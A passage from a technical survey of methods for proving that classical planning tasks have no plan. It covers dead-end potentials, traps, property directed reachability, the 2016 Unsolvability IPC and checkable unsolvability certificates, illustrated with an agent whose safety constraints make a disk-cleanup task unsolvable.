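Hoffmann and colleagues prove that both rules are safe, which means they never combine a dead end with a state that has a plan. If the planner uses only safe rules, the final graph has a plan exactly when the task does, so merge-and-shrink can determine whether a plan exists without any search. If the graphs become too large, however, the planner has to combine nodes that are not equivalent, and the final graph may have a path to the goal even though the task has no plan.

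In tests on 183 unsolvable tasks, the new shrinking rules had a smaller effect than the order in which the planner merged variables. With standard lossless shrinking, the planner proved 87 tasks unsolvable using an older merge order and 101 using a newer one. Adding the new shrinking rules raised this to 111, and all ten additional tasks were sliding-tile puzzles.

### Weighing the state

Some tasks are unsolvable because of a quantity that the actions preserve. Dead-end potentials look for such a quantity automatically. As Seipp and colleagues describe the method, it assigns a numerical weight to each fact, or to each combination of facts up to some size. The potential of a state is the sum of the weights of everything that is true in it. A task is unsolvable if there are weights that satisfy two conditions:

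1. No action ever lowers the potential.
2. The potential of the initial state is higher than that of every goal state.

The agent would have to lower the potential to reach the goal, and no action does that.

It would be hopeless to check these conditions state by state, but it isn't necessary. If only single facts have weights, an action that changes some variables from old values to new ones changes the potential by

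(sum of the weights of the new values) − (sum of the weights of the old values).

The first condition requires this to be at least zero, which gives one linear inequality per action. Once the planner has rewritten the task in a suitable standard form, the second condition is also linear in the weights. A fast solver for linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem, can therefore find the weights or show that none exist. The default version used by Seipp and colleagues also gives weights to pairs of facts.

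The method works especially well on a puzzle played on an n × n board, with squares numbered (x, y) from (0, 0) in one corner. The squares (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a prison. At the start, each of these squares holds one pebble and all the others are empty. If (x+1, y) and (x, y+1) are both on the board and empty, the player may replace a pebble on (x, y) with one pebble on each of those two squares. The goal is to get every pebble out of the prison.

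To see why this is impossible, give a pebble on (x, y) the weight 2^−(x+y). A move removes this weight and adds two pebbles that weigh half as much each:

2^−(x+1+y) + 2^−(x+y+1) = 2 · 2^−(x+y+1) = 2^−(x+y)

The total therefore stays the same. At the start it is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so it is always 2.

In a goal state, all the pebbles are outside the prison, with at most one on each square. Their total weight can't be more than the weight of all the squares outside the prison. The weights of the whole board add up to

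(1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 2^−(n−1))² = (2 − 2^(1−n))²

which is less than 4 for every n. The prison accounts for 2 of this, so the remaining squares add up to less than 2. On a 4 × 4 board, they add up to about 1.52. Every goal state thus has a potential below 2, no move ever changes the potential, and the puzzle is unsolvable on a board of any size.

The number of positions an exhaustive search must check grows very quickly with the size of the board. The linear program needs one weight per square and one inequality per move. Dead-end potentials proved every pebbling task in the 2016 competition unsolvable without any search.

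The method fails if no weighted sum of small combinations of facts has the right properties. Seipp and colleagues did not get comparable results on sliding-tile puzzles, where half of all arrangements are unreachable because a certain permutation is even when it would have to be odd. Whether the permutation is even or odd depends on all the tiles at once, which is probably why weights on one or two facts don't capture it.

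### Resources that run out

Limited fuel, money or battery charge often makes a task unsolvable, and Seipp and colleagues developed a separate test for these resources. The test first looks for a variable that can never return to an earlier value, such as the fuel level of a truck that cannot refuel. The values of such a variable form a graph without cycles, which limits how often the agent can change it.

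Suppose a truck has 10 units of fuel. The planner removes the fuel level from the task and instead counts the fuel that each driving action burns. This makes the task smaller, because states that differed only in their fuel level are now the same. The planner then looks for the plan that burns the least fuel in the smaller task. If that plan burns 12 units, no plan fits within the 10 units, and the original task is unsolvable.

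This is the only method here that benefits from good distance estimates, such as those from LM-cut and other ordinary heuristics, because the planner has to find the minimum plan cost. In general, the planner has no information that the variable represents fuel, so it uses a linear program to choose costs that make the test as strong as possible.

The implementation can handle only one resource at a time. In one group of tasks, two rovers each had limited energy. When the planner treated one rover's energy as the resource and removed it from the task, only that rover's actions had a cost. Seipp and colleagues report that the other rover could then achieve every goal at zero cost, so the test was of little help.

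### Traps and invariants

A planner can also look for a logical formula that explains why the goal is unreachable. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) distinguishes invariants, which are true in the initial state and every state reachable from it, from traps, which stay true once they become true, whatever the agent does. If a trap contradicts the goal, every state that satisfies the trap is a dead end, and if the initial state satisfies it, the task is unsolvable.

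For the full disk with its four constraints, this formula is such a trap:

the photos are on the disk, and the logs are on the disk, and there is no copy of the photos on the server, and the package is not installed.

The formula is true at the start. While it is true, the compiled constraints block every action that would change the photos, the logs or the server. The package doesn't fit, because everything except the photos and the logs adds up to only 2 GB. Since no action can make the formula false, the package will never be installed.

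The states that satisfy a trap form an inductive set, meaning that no action leads out of the set. If an inductive set contains the initial state and no goal state, the task is unsolvable. Most of the other proofs can be put in the same form. For dead-end potentials, the set consists of all states whose potential is at least that of the initial state. For the relaxation that ignores deletions, it consists of all states made up only of facts that the planner collected.

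The algorithm by Lipovetzky and colleagues finds traps that consist of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative combines at most k conditions. The disk formula above is a single alternative with four conditions. The running time is exponential in k, so k has to stay small, and the algorithm misses any trap that needs longer combinations. The planner computes the traps once, before the search, and can then quickly test each new state against them, whereas h² must be recomputed for every state.

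### Searching everything, more cleverly

When no short argument turns up, the planner can fall back on exhaustive search. Symbolic search processes whole sets of states instead of one state at a time. It stores the sets in binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent logical formulas, and computes the successors of an entire set in one operation. How well this works depends on how compactly the diagrams can represent the sets.

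In *SymPA*, Torralba (2016) adapted a symbolic planner that had won a competition for finding optimal plans, and found that some of its strengths did not help prove that no plan exists. That planner searches forward from the initial state and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. If the shortest plan has 20 steps, each search has to cover only about 10, which saves a lot of work because the number of states often grows exponentially with depth. If there is no plan, the searches never meet, so one of them has to run out of states, and the work on the other may be wasted.

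Torralba still runs both directions because either search may be much easier than the other, and it is hard to predict which. Each search can also make the other easier. For example, a state that a completed backward search never reached is a dead end, so the forward search can skip it.

When both searches become too large, SymPA leaves out one variable after another until a search is small enough to continue. If that search ends without a solution, the task is unsolvable. Otherwise, the planner keeps any dead ends it has found and tries other variables. It begins with a strict limit on diagram size, which makes it try many small projections. After 300 seconds, it raises the limit every second.

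Other techniques reduce the number of states to explore. Torralba and colleagues use dominance pruning, which discards a state if the planner has already explored one that is at least as good. For example, a truck with 7 units of fuel can do everything the same truck could do from the same place with 5. If the goal can't be reached with 7 units, it can't be reached with 5 either.

### Ruling out one more step at a time

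Aaron Bradley developed property directed reachability for checking hardware designs. It uses a SAT solver to rule out plans of length 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it can often stop long before it reaches an upper bound on the length of a shortest plan. Suda's *Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning* (2014) was the first study of its use in planning.

The planner keeps a series of layers. Layer i is a set of states that includes every state from which the goal is at most i steps away, and usually many others. At first, layer 0 contains the goal states and every other layer contains all states. The planner then tries to build a path toward the goal one layer at a time. At each step, it uses the SAT solver to check whether the current state has a successor in the next layer down. Each check covers only one step, so the formulas don't grow with the length of the plan.

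If there is no such successor, the planner looks for a small set of facts about the current state that is enough to rule one out. It then removes all states with those facts from the layer, usually including many it has never visited.

One possible run on the full disk, with the constraints compiled in, goes like this:

1. The package is not installed at the start, so there is no plan of length 0.
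2. No single action installs it. The explanation is that the photos and the logs are on the disk, which leaves too little space whatever else the agent removes. The planner therefore removes from layer 1 every state in which both are on the disk and the package is not installed.
3. No action leads from the start into what remains of layer 1. The explanation is the same, with one addition: there is no copy of the photos on the server. (If there were a copy, the agent could delete the photos.) The planner removes all states with these four properties from layer 2.
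4. The planner checks whether it can remove the same states from layer 3. It can, because every action that is possible in such a state leads to another state with the same four properties. Layers 2 and 3 are now identical.

The planner can stop here because layers 2 and 3 are the same. Every state with a successor in layer 2 belongs to layer 3, and therefore to layer 2, so no action leads into layer 2 from outside. The initial state is outside layer 2 and all the goal states are inside it, so no plan of any length exists. The states outside layer 2 are exactly those that satisfy the trap in the previous example, so the planner has found that trap without being given it. Testing one plan length after another would have required checking lengths up to 63, the general bound for six yes-or-no facts.

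Suda proves that the method always ends with the right answer, given enough time. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in the number of facts, and some tasks have no compact explanation for the planner to find. He also replaced the SAT solver with a planning-specific procedure that answers each single-step question in polynomial time and was faster in his tests. *Property Directed Reachability for Planning Revisited* (Clifton and Gretton, 2023) develops the approach further. *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* (Eriksson and Helmert, 2020) shows that the approach needs only small changes to produce proofs that others can check.

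Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann brought a similar kind of learning to ordinary search through states. Their planner searches depth first and uses a heuristic related to h² that tracks a chosen set of fact combinations. If the planner explores everything reachable from a state without finding the goal, that state is a dead end that the heuristic failed to detect. The planner then adds fact combinations to the heuristic until it detects that dead end. The improved heuristic often detects similar dead ends elsewhere, so the planner doesn't have to explore them. However, each added combination makes the heuristic slower to compute.

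### Which method to try first

No method is best on all tasks. The table shows how many tasks six methods proved unsolvable in the 2014 tests by Hoffmann and colleagues. Each method had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. The merge-and-shrink result is for the version with the new safe rules. The h² method ran only once, on the initial state, while hmax ran on every state during a search.

| Type of task | Tasks | Blind search | hmax | h² | Projections | Symbolic search | Merge-and-shrink |
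|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents passing through a narrow gap | 25 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Contradictory logical formulas | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Transport (Mystery) | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Deliveries with too little fuel | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Peg solitaire | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Rovers with too little energy | 25 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
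| Sliding tiles | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Purchases with too little money | 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 183 | 66 | 78 | 23 | 39 | 73 | 111 |

Merge-and-shrink had the highest total but the lowest score on the narrow gap, where the much simpler hmax did best. h² had the lowest total, but it was the only method that proved all nine Mystery tasks unsolvable. Blind search was enough for peg solitaire. Combinations did better than single methods. With h² as a first step, merge-and-shrink's total rose from 111 to 119, and symbolic search's from 73 to 98.

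More recent results for temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap, show the same pattern. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, from 2025, compares a verified checker with several planners and model checkers. In one group of tasks, a robot must start a set of jobs within one time window and finish them within another. If all the jobs must start within 2 minutes of each other and end within 3, their durations can differ by at most 5 minutes, so jobs of 4 and 12 minutes make the task unsolvable. The model checker nuXmv did particularly well on these tasks because it looks for an invariant that compares the times instead of exploring the states. Every method, including nuXmv, struggled with another group of tasks.

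Proofs of unsolvability also have new uses. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) aims to find and repair flaws in planning tasks by making the tasks unsolvable. This approach would suit a model whose "goal" is something that must never happen.

Since it is hard to predict which method will work, it makes sense to run several, starting with those that need little computation. Seipp and colleagues chose their order by experiment, tuning 23 configurations of Fast Downward and running them on 928 tasks. Three configurations they designed themselves, all starting with h², together solved every task that any of the 23 had solved. Their main planner ran dead-end potentials for 1 second and the dead-end database for 4 seconds, because each often succeeds either immediately or only after a long time. It then spent up to 420 seconds on the resource test, 1,275 on the dead-end database and 100 on potentials.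 Potentials came last because they need little memory, which made the planner less likely to run out of memory before the end.

For a task with safety constraints, the evidence supports roughly this order:

1. Compile the constraints into the actions. Some actions may become impossible, as three of them do on the full disk, and every later step benefits.
2. Run the test that ignores deletions, then h². Remove every action that h² shows to be impossible.
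3. Spend a few seconds each on dead-end potentials and on projections onto a few variables.
4. If some variable can only run down, run the resource test.
5. Give most of the remaining time to a search that uses stored dead ends, to merge-and-shrink or to property directed reachability. If several processors are available, run them side by side, since they tend to succeed on different tasks.

The agent usually doesn't know in advance whether the task is solvable, and most of these methods never produce a plan. It should therefore run an ordinary planner alongside them and stop as soon as one of them finds a plan or proves that none exists.

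## The 2016 Unsolvability International Planning Competition

Researchers have compared their planners at the International Planning Competition (IPC) since 1998. Before 2016, an unsolvable task there generally counted as a bug in the test set, whereas competitions for SAT solvers and constraint solvers commonly mixed solvable and unsolvable problems. In *Unplannability IPC Track* (2015), Muise and Lipovetzky therefore proposed a separate contest for proving that no plan exists. Their paper appeared in *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on The International Planning Competition* (2015), edited by Chrpa, McCluskey and colleagues.

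Muise and Lipovetzky called unsolvability "an insular topic" in planning research and hoped that a contest would attract more people to it. They pointed to uses such as finding mistakes in plans written by hand, looking for ways to break into software, and verifying systems. In one earlier project, researchers studied cellular automata by running a complete planner from many initial states toward the same goal and recording which states had no plan. Better proofs of unsolvability would also help ordinary planners avoid dead ends.

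### The rules

The Unsolvability International Planning Competition ran in April and May 2016. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task, and had to print "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". It earned points only for unsolvable tasks that it labeled "unsolvable".

The organizers did not ask for proofs, so cheating was a concern. If every task had been unsolvable, a program that always printed "unsolvable" would have had a perfect score, so the organizers included solvable tasks too. A program could also run an ordinary planner for a few minutes and print "unsolvable" if it found no plan. To catch this, the organizers wanted some of the solvable tasks to be hard for the best planners of the time. They also wanted no obvious difference in how solvable and unsolvable tasks were written, so that a program couldn't tell them apart without planning. They warned that not every domain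 (a family of tasks with the same actions) would meet these standards.

A planner that reported "unsolvable" for even one solvable task was disqualified from the whole domain. In a domain with 25 unsolvable tasks and 5 solvable ones, for example, a program that always guessed "unsolvable" would score 0 instead of 25. A planner that printed "unknown" when it was unsure would keep every point it had earned. The organizers supplied a script that printed "unknown" if a planner stopped without an answer.

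Solvable tasks earned no points because a planner could otherwise do well by finding plans, which the other IPC tracks already tested. The time limit mattered because a complete planner would eventually settle every task. The organizers broke ties with the standard IPC time score, which divides the fastest planner's time on each task by the scored planner's time. A planner that takes twice as long as the fastest gets half a point.

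The original proposal would also have disqualified a planner for calling an unsolvable task solvable. Under the final rules, a planner that made this mistake only lost the point. The change seems reasonable, because a false "solvable" is much easier to notice than a false "unsolvable".

Any complete planner could in principle enter, but Muise and Lipovetzky suspected that existing planners might contain bugs that appeared only when a search ran to the end. The timetable therefore included an optional round of feedback on buggy output before the final deadline.

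### The entrants

The entries included these 15 planners:

| Main technique | Planners |
|---|---|
| Several methods in sequence | Aidos 1, Aidos 2, Aidos 3 |
| Stored dead ends | Fast Downward Dead-End Pattern Database |
| Merge-and-shrink | MS-unsat, MS-unsat-irr |
| Dominance pruning | SimulationDominance |
| Symbolic search | SymPA, SymPA-irr |
| Gradually strengthened relaxations | h++, Django |
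| Property directed reachability, after a short blind search | Reachlunch |
| Learning from dead ends during the search | CLone |
| Searching loosely connected parts separately | Decoupled search |
| First-order theorem proving | iProverPlan |

The versions ending in "irr" also remove actions that they can prove unnecessary for reaching the goal.

Django starts from the relaxation that ignores deletions and restores the normal behavior of one variable after another until the relaxed task has no plan. Gnad, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016), in *Django*, give the example of a truck with too little fuel to deliver its packages. A projection that leaves out the packages has no goal left, so it is trivially solvable. Django can relax the packages and still require their delivery, so the relaxed task remains unsolvable for lack of fuel. On the 183 tasks from 2014, a version with a better rule for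 choosing variables proved 124 unsolvable, compared with 119 for the best earlier methods. The developers found this rule only after the submission deadline.

Decoupled search looks for a central part of the task, such as the trucks, through which all the other parts interact. Once the planner has fixed a route for the trucks, it can work out each package's possible positions independently instead of listing every combination. If it finds no suitable structure, it runs an ordinary search.

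iProverPlan works with the general description of an action, such as "drive a truck from one place to another", and avoids writing out a copy for every truck and pair of places. It looks for a number k such that no plan has k steps or fewer, and such that k steps without reaching the goal can never lead to the goal in the next one. Together, these two facts rule out plans of any length.

Research on the topic was still rather insular. Eight of the 15 planners came mainly from Saarland University and four from a team led by researchers in Basel. Eleven used the same h² preprocessing, and most were extensions of Fast Downward, so the contest partly compared different additions to the same program.

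### How Aidos won

Aidos took first place. All three versions proved more tasks unsolvable than every other competitor, according to Seipp and colleagues.

The team had used a program called SMAC to search for good planner settings. In the first round, SMAC ran ten times on each of 14 sets of training tasks, with 12 hours of computing time per run. The team then chose the components of Aidos 1 and 2 by hand. Aidos 2 used the same three methods as Aidos 1 but split the time almost equally among them, whereas Aidos 1 gave more time to stored dead ends. Both began with very short runs, partly because of the tie-breaking rule. For Aidos 3, an algorithm built a schedule of 11 components from the tuning results.

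After the competition, Seipp and colleagues reran the three Aidos versions and their main components on the same hardware. Of 455 tasks, Aidos 1 proved 263 unsolvable, Aidos 2 proved 261 and Aidos 3 proved 251. Blind search with the same preprocessing proved 174. The table shows the results by domain, all with h² preprocessing. The results for stored dead ends are from the version that collected them for up to 300 seconds. A dash means the resource test found no resource to use.

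| Domain | Tasks | Blind search | Potentials | Stored dead ends | Resource test | Aidos 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bag-barman | 40 | 12 | 8 | 12 | – | 12 |
| bag-gripper | 30 | 6 | 25 | 4 | – | 25 |
| bag-transport | 58 | 22 | 29 | 22 | – | 28 |
| bottleneck | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | – | 25 |
| cave-diving | 30 | 8 | 7 | 8 | – | 9 |
| chessboard-pebbling | 23 | 6 | 23 | 6 | – | 23 |
| diagnosis | 32 | 6 | 4 | 6 | – | 6 |
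| document-transfer | 34 | 12 | 13 | 12 | – | 13 |
| over-nomystery | 29 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| over-rovers | 26 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| over-tpp | 34 | 18 | 19 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| pegsol | 29 | 24 | 24 | 24 | – | 24 |
| pegsol-row5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 | – | 15 |
| sliding-tiles | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | 10 |
| tetris | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | – | 20 |
| Total | 455 | 174 | 234 | 195 | 34 | 263 |

The task counts probably include solvable tasks. Seipp and colleagues write that potentials recognized every unsolvable task in bag-gripper, bag-transport and pegsol-row5, yet the table lists 25 of 30, 29 of 58 and 15 of 20 for these domains. If the remaining tasks were solvable, Aidos proved a larger share of the unsolvable tasks than 263 of 455. It would also mean that bottleneck, chessboard-pebbling and tetris had no solvable tasks, so a program that always guessed "unsolvable" in those domains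 would have made no errors there.

Potentials proved far more tasks unsolvable than any other single component. They proved every task in chessboard-pebbling (the puzzle about freeing pebbles from a prison) and every task in tetris, where stored dead ends did no better than blind search. But potentials proved only 5 tasks in over-nomystery, while stored dead ends proved 14, as many as Aidos 1. In sliding-tiles, every method proved the same 10 tasks. Seipp and colleagues concluded that the tasks in this domain were either too easy or too hard to tell the methods apart.

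Picking the best single component for each domain in hindsight, including a version that collected dead ends for only one second, would also have given a total of 263. Aidos 1 reached that total without that hindsight. It lost a few tasks by dividing its time among components, but gained others in domains such as over-rovers, where it proved more tasks unsolvable than any component did alone.

Much of the success came from h² preprocessing. Without it, Aidos 1 would have proved 243 tasks unsolvable and blind search 137. The effect was largest in bag-gripper, where potentials proved 25 tasks unsolvable with h² and only 6 without it. In bottleneck, h² proved every task unsolvable before the search began.

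Preprocessing, however, lowered the resource test's total from 48 to 34, including a drop from 9 to 1 in over-rovers. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that the test only accepts a variable if leaving it out reduces the number of distinct actions by at least 15%, and h² changes both the actions and the variables. Seipp and colleagues concluded that the resource test gave no advantage on the competition's tasks, since stored dead ends did about as well or better.

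More computing time made little difference overall. The planner with stored dead ends proved 193 tasks unsolvable when it spent one second collecting them and 195 when it spent 300 seconds. The extra time helped in the three "over-" domains, where the planner proved 51 tasks unsolvable instead of 45, but in some other domains it proved fewer. An agent with a user waiting for an answer could therefore get most of the benefit from short runs, at least on tasks like these. Few tasks needed more than 2 GB of memory.

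Aidos's weak result in the diagnosis domain was due to a software fault. It crashed on some tasks because Fast Downward's translator, which converts the input into the planner's internal form, produced conditional effects. With a workaround, Aidos 1 proved 11 tasks in the domain unsolvable instead of 6. A crash only lowers a planner's score, but an error in shared code that produced false answers could have affected many entrants at once.

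### Limits, budgets and safety constraints

The competition used classical planning tasks, which have no way to mark a condition as a safety constraint that someone could withdraw. The domains most relevant to safety constraints are over-nomystery (limited fuel), over-rovers (limited energy) and over-tpp (limited money). "Over" is short for oversubscription, meaning there are more goals than the available resources can achieve.

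A proof of unsolvability works the same way whether such a limit is physical or chosen by someone. Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy and no way to recharge, and its operator adds the safety constraint that the battery must never fall below 3. If each action requires only as much energy as it uses, the rover can do exactly what it could do with 7 units and no constraint. A planner that can prove the 7-unit task unsolvable can therefore prove the constrained task unsolvable too. The same reasoning applies to a spending cap. The results in these three domains are therefore some evidence of how well planners would handle safety constraints that set a budget or a reserve.

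They are less informative about constraints that forbid a particular kind of state. In the full-disk example, the rule against uploading personal files removes an action but changes no quantity. No domain in the competition was designed to test rules of this kind.

Muise and Lipovetzky had listed oversubscribed tasks as a possible source of benchmarks. They also suggested taking a task whose minimum plan cost was known and requiring a plan with a lower cost. Something similar happens when a user sets a budget slightly too low. The task was solvable before the limit was added, and raising the limit by as little as one unit may make it solvable again.

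When Seipp and colleagues made unsolvable tasks for training Aidos, they often changed a quantity in a domain from an earlier competition. They reduced the fuel available at each location in NoMystery, limited what cave divers could carry, and provided fewer spanners than there were nuts to tighten. Tasks like these are easy to produce in large numbers, but each is a single task with too little of something, and a planner tested on it never has to work out whether the shortage or some other condition makes the task unsolvable.

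A test designed for safety constraints would need two versions of each task, with and without the constraints, and some tasks that are unsolvable in both. It would also need tasks whose safe plans are much harder to find than their unsafe ones. The competition's hard solvable tasks served a similar purpose, since they penalized planners that reported a task unsolvable just because a long search had found no plan.

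### What the competition left out

Each planner gave a one-word answer, which the organizers could check against what they knew about the task, but they couldn't check the reasoning behind it. A planner with a faulty proof method therefore still earned the point whenever the task happened to be unsolvable. Muise and Lipovetzky had decided against requiring certificates because no standard format existed and they didn't want to exclude any type of planner from the first contest. The 2009 constraint solver competition, described in another paper in the volume edited by Chrpa and colleagues, had a similar gap, since solvers had to print a solution when they answered "satisfiable" but didn't have to print any evidence when they answered "unsatisfiable".

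The planners also didn't have to identify the conditions that made a task unsolvable or suggest a change that would make it solvable. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a planner would be useful to someone whose request has failed. Merge-and-shrink, for example, can prove that no plan exists without producing anything a user would recognize as a reason.

The organizers of ICAPS, the main planning conference, described the contest as "inaugural" in *ICKEPS 2016* (2016), but it does not seem to have become a regular event. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition*, by Coles, Coles and colleagues, lists tracks up to 2018 and gives only 2016 for unsolvability. The tasks, planners and evaluation scripts are public, and Seipp and colleagues released the code for the winner, Aidos, again in 2020 and maintain a version for newer compilers. Researchers can therefore still compare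 new planners with Aidos.

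## Certificates that let others check the proof

When a planner finds a plan, anyone can check it with tools such as VAL and INVAL. A planner that concludes that no plan exists usually prints only a message, with no evidence to check. Eriksson (2019), in *Certifying Planning Systems*, explains that modern planners are often too complex to prove correct in full. Developers instead prove that a high-level description of the algorithm is correct and test the program on tasks with known answers, but the program can still contain bugs.

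The gap matters most when the person who receives the answer did not run the planner. In *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2020) describe an internet provider that wants to build antenna towers. The supplier claims that the provider needs at least a certain number of towers, and supports this with a tool that returns "unsolvable" for any smaller number. The provider can trust the tool blindly or demand some guarantee. The user of the full disk has the same choice when an agent reports that it cannot install the package without breaking a constraint.

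A certifying algorithm provides such a guarantee by outputting a certificate with each answer, which is a proof of the answer that a separate, simpler program can check. Unit tests cover a few inputs chosen in advance, and a formal proof of the whole program covers all inputs but takes a great deal of work. A certificate covers each input as it comes up. The planner may still contain bugs, but if the certificate is valid, this answer is right. Competitions for SAT solvers have long required certificates from solvers that report a formula as unsatisfiable.

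A certificate format for planning should allow a certificate for every unsolvable task and for no solvable one. Producing the certificate should add at most polynomial overhead to the planner's work, and checking it should take time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. The format should also suit many kinds of planners, so that people need to trust only one checker.

### Inductive certificates

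Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, based their first format on inductive sets. An inductive certificate is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

1. The initial state is in S.
2. No goal state is in S.
3. No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

To see that this is enough, suppose S meets the conditions and there is a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. By the first condition, s₀ is in S. By the third, whenever one of these states is in S, the next one is too, so sₙ is in S. But sₙ is a goal state, which contradicts the second condition, so there is no plan.

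Conversely, if a task is unsolvable, the set of all states the agent can reach meets all three conditions. A certificate therefore exists exactly when the task is unsolvable.

The smallest possible certificate is the set of reachable states, the largest is the set of all dead ends, and there are usually many in between. The planner can therefore include states the agent will never reach if this makes the set easier to describe.

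### A certificate for the full disk

For the full disk with its four constraints compiled in, a checker would reject the natural first certificate, which is the set of states in which the photos, the logs and the compiler are on the disk and the package is not installed. This set contains the initial state and no goal state, but it fails the third condition. It includes states in which the server has a copy of the photos, and there the compiled constraints allow the agent to delete the photos from the disk, which leads out of the set. The agent can never reach those states, because it may not upload anything, but the third condition applies to every state in the set, reachable or not.

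Adding "there is no copy of the photos on the server" solves the problem. The set now contains just two states, one with the cache and one without it. A checker goes through the actions:

| Action | What it requires after compilation | Result within the set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | The cache is on the disk | Only the cache changes, so the new state is also in the set |
| Upload the photos | Never allowed | No new state |
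| Delete the photos | A copy on the server | Not applicable, because there is no copy |
| Delete the logs | Never allowed | No new state |
| Delete the compiler | Never allowed | No new state |
| Install the package | 4 GB free | Not applicable, because at most 1 GB is free |

No action leads out of the set, so the certificate is valid. The checker doesn't need to know which planner found the set or how.

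### Why the description of the set matters

A checker can go through two states one at a time, but certificates for larger tasks may cover billions. The planner therefore describes the set with a logical formula φ that is true in exactly the states of the set. In the disk example, φ is

d ∧ l ∧ k ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬p

where d, l and k mean that the photos, logs and compiler are on the disk, s means that there is a copy of the photos on the server and p means that the package is installed.

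To test the third condition for an action a, the checker builds a second formula, τₐ, that links the facts before the action to the facts after it, which it marks with a prime. If c means that the cache is on the disk, the formula for clearing the cache is

c ∧ ¬c′ ∧ (d ↔ d′) ∧ (l ↔ l′) ∧ (k ↔ k′) ∧ (s ↔ s′) ∧ (p ↔ p′).

The action keeps the agent inside the set if φ and τₐ together imply φ′, which is φ with a prime on every fact. This one test covers all the states in the set.

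For arbitrary formulas, testing such an implication is as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. The checker might then need as long as the planner did. Eriksson and colleagues therefore concentrate on three restricted formats for which the test takes polynomial time:

- binary decision diagrams, which symbolic search also uses
- Horn formulas, which are lists of "or" conditions with at most one unnegated fact in each
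- 2-CNF formulas, which are lists of "or" conditions with at most two facts in each, negated or not.

The disk formula fits all three, but many sets have a short description in only one or two. When h² proves a task unsolvable, for example, the certificate is a list of conditions of the form "p and q are not both true". This list is both a Horn formula and a 2-CNF formula, but the corresponding decision diagram may be enormous. Merge-and-shrink, by contrast, naturally produces a decision diagram.

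When a search prunes dead ends along the way, its certificate is a collection of sets, because no single set is convenient to use. The collection has one set for each state the planner explored and at least one to cover the dead ends the heuristic detected. The checker tests whether each action leads from each set into some set in the collection. This avoids computing the union of all the sets, but both the certificate and the checking time grow with the search.

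The restricted formats make checking fast relative to the size of the certificate, but the certificate can be exponentially larger than the task. Unless NP = PSPACE, which few researchers believe, some unsolvable tasks have no short certificate in any format that a program can check quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, where "short" means polynomial in the size of the input. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether none exists is also PSPACE-complete, because a procedure with bounded memory can reverse its answer. If every unsolvable task had a short, quickly checkable certificate, deciding whether a task is unsolvable would be in NP. Every problem in PSPACE would then be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal.

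### Proofs made of small steps

A single set is also an awkward way to record most planners' reasoning. They rule out one part of the state space, use that result to rule out another, and continue until nothing is left. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) presents a second kind of certificate that follows this reasoning step by step.

In the proof system, a state is dead if no plan passes through it. This includes dead ends and states that the agent can never reach from the initial state. A set is dead if all its states are dead. A proof shows that one set after another is dead until it reaches the initial state or the set of all goal states. Every plan starts at the initial state and ends in a goal state, so if either the initial state or the set of all goal states is dead, the task is unsolvable.

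Proofs have two ingredients. Basic statements are facts about the particular task, such as "every state in X is also in Y" or "every action applied in X leads to a state in X or Y". The checker tests these against the task, and the system only permits forms that it can test in polynomial time. Derivation rules are true for all tasks, and Eriksson and colleagues proved them once and for all. Some are simple, such as the rule that every subset of a dead set is dead. The most important one generalizes the inductive certificate:

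If every action applied in S leads to a state in S or in S′, and S′ is dead, and the goal states in S are dead, then S is dead.

A plan passing through S could never leave it, since the only way out is through dead states. The plan would have to end in a goal state inside S, but those are dead too, so no such plan exists. Similar rules work backward from the goal.

The first attempt at a certificate for the full disk can be part of a valid proof. Take the simplest way of enforcing the constraints, in which every action and the goal require all four of them to be true. Let V be the set of all violating states, and let S again be the set of states in which the photos, the logs and the compiler are on the disk and the package is not installed. The proof has 12 steps:

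| Step | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The empty set is dead | Rule |
| 2 | No action leads out of V | Basic statement: no action applies in V |
| 3 | V contains no goal state | Basic statement |
| 4 | The goal states in V are dead | Rule, from 1 and 3 |
| 5 | V is dead | Rule, from 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Every action applied in S leads to S or V | Basic statement |
| 7 | S contains no goal state | Basic statement |
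| 8 | The goal states in S are dead | Rule, from 1 and 7 |
| 9 | S is dead | Rule, from 5, 6 and 8 |
| 10 | The initial state is in S | Basic statement |
| 11 | The initial state is dead | Rule, from 9 and 10 |
| 12 | The task is unsolvable | Rule, from 11 |

In step 6, clearing the cache or uploading the photos leaves the agent in S. Deleting the photos from a state in S breaks C1 if the server has no copy. If the server does have a copy, C2 is already broken and no action applies. Deleting the logs or the compiler leads to V, and there is never enough space for the package.

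The checker has to examine the planning task in only five of the steps. In the other seven, it compares the text of the statements with the text of the rules, without considering what the sets contain.

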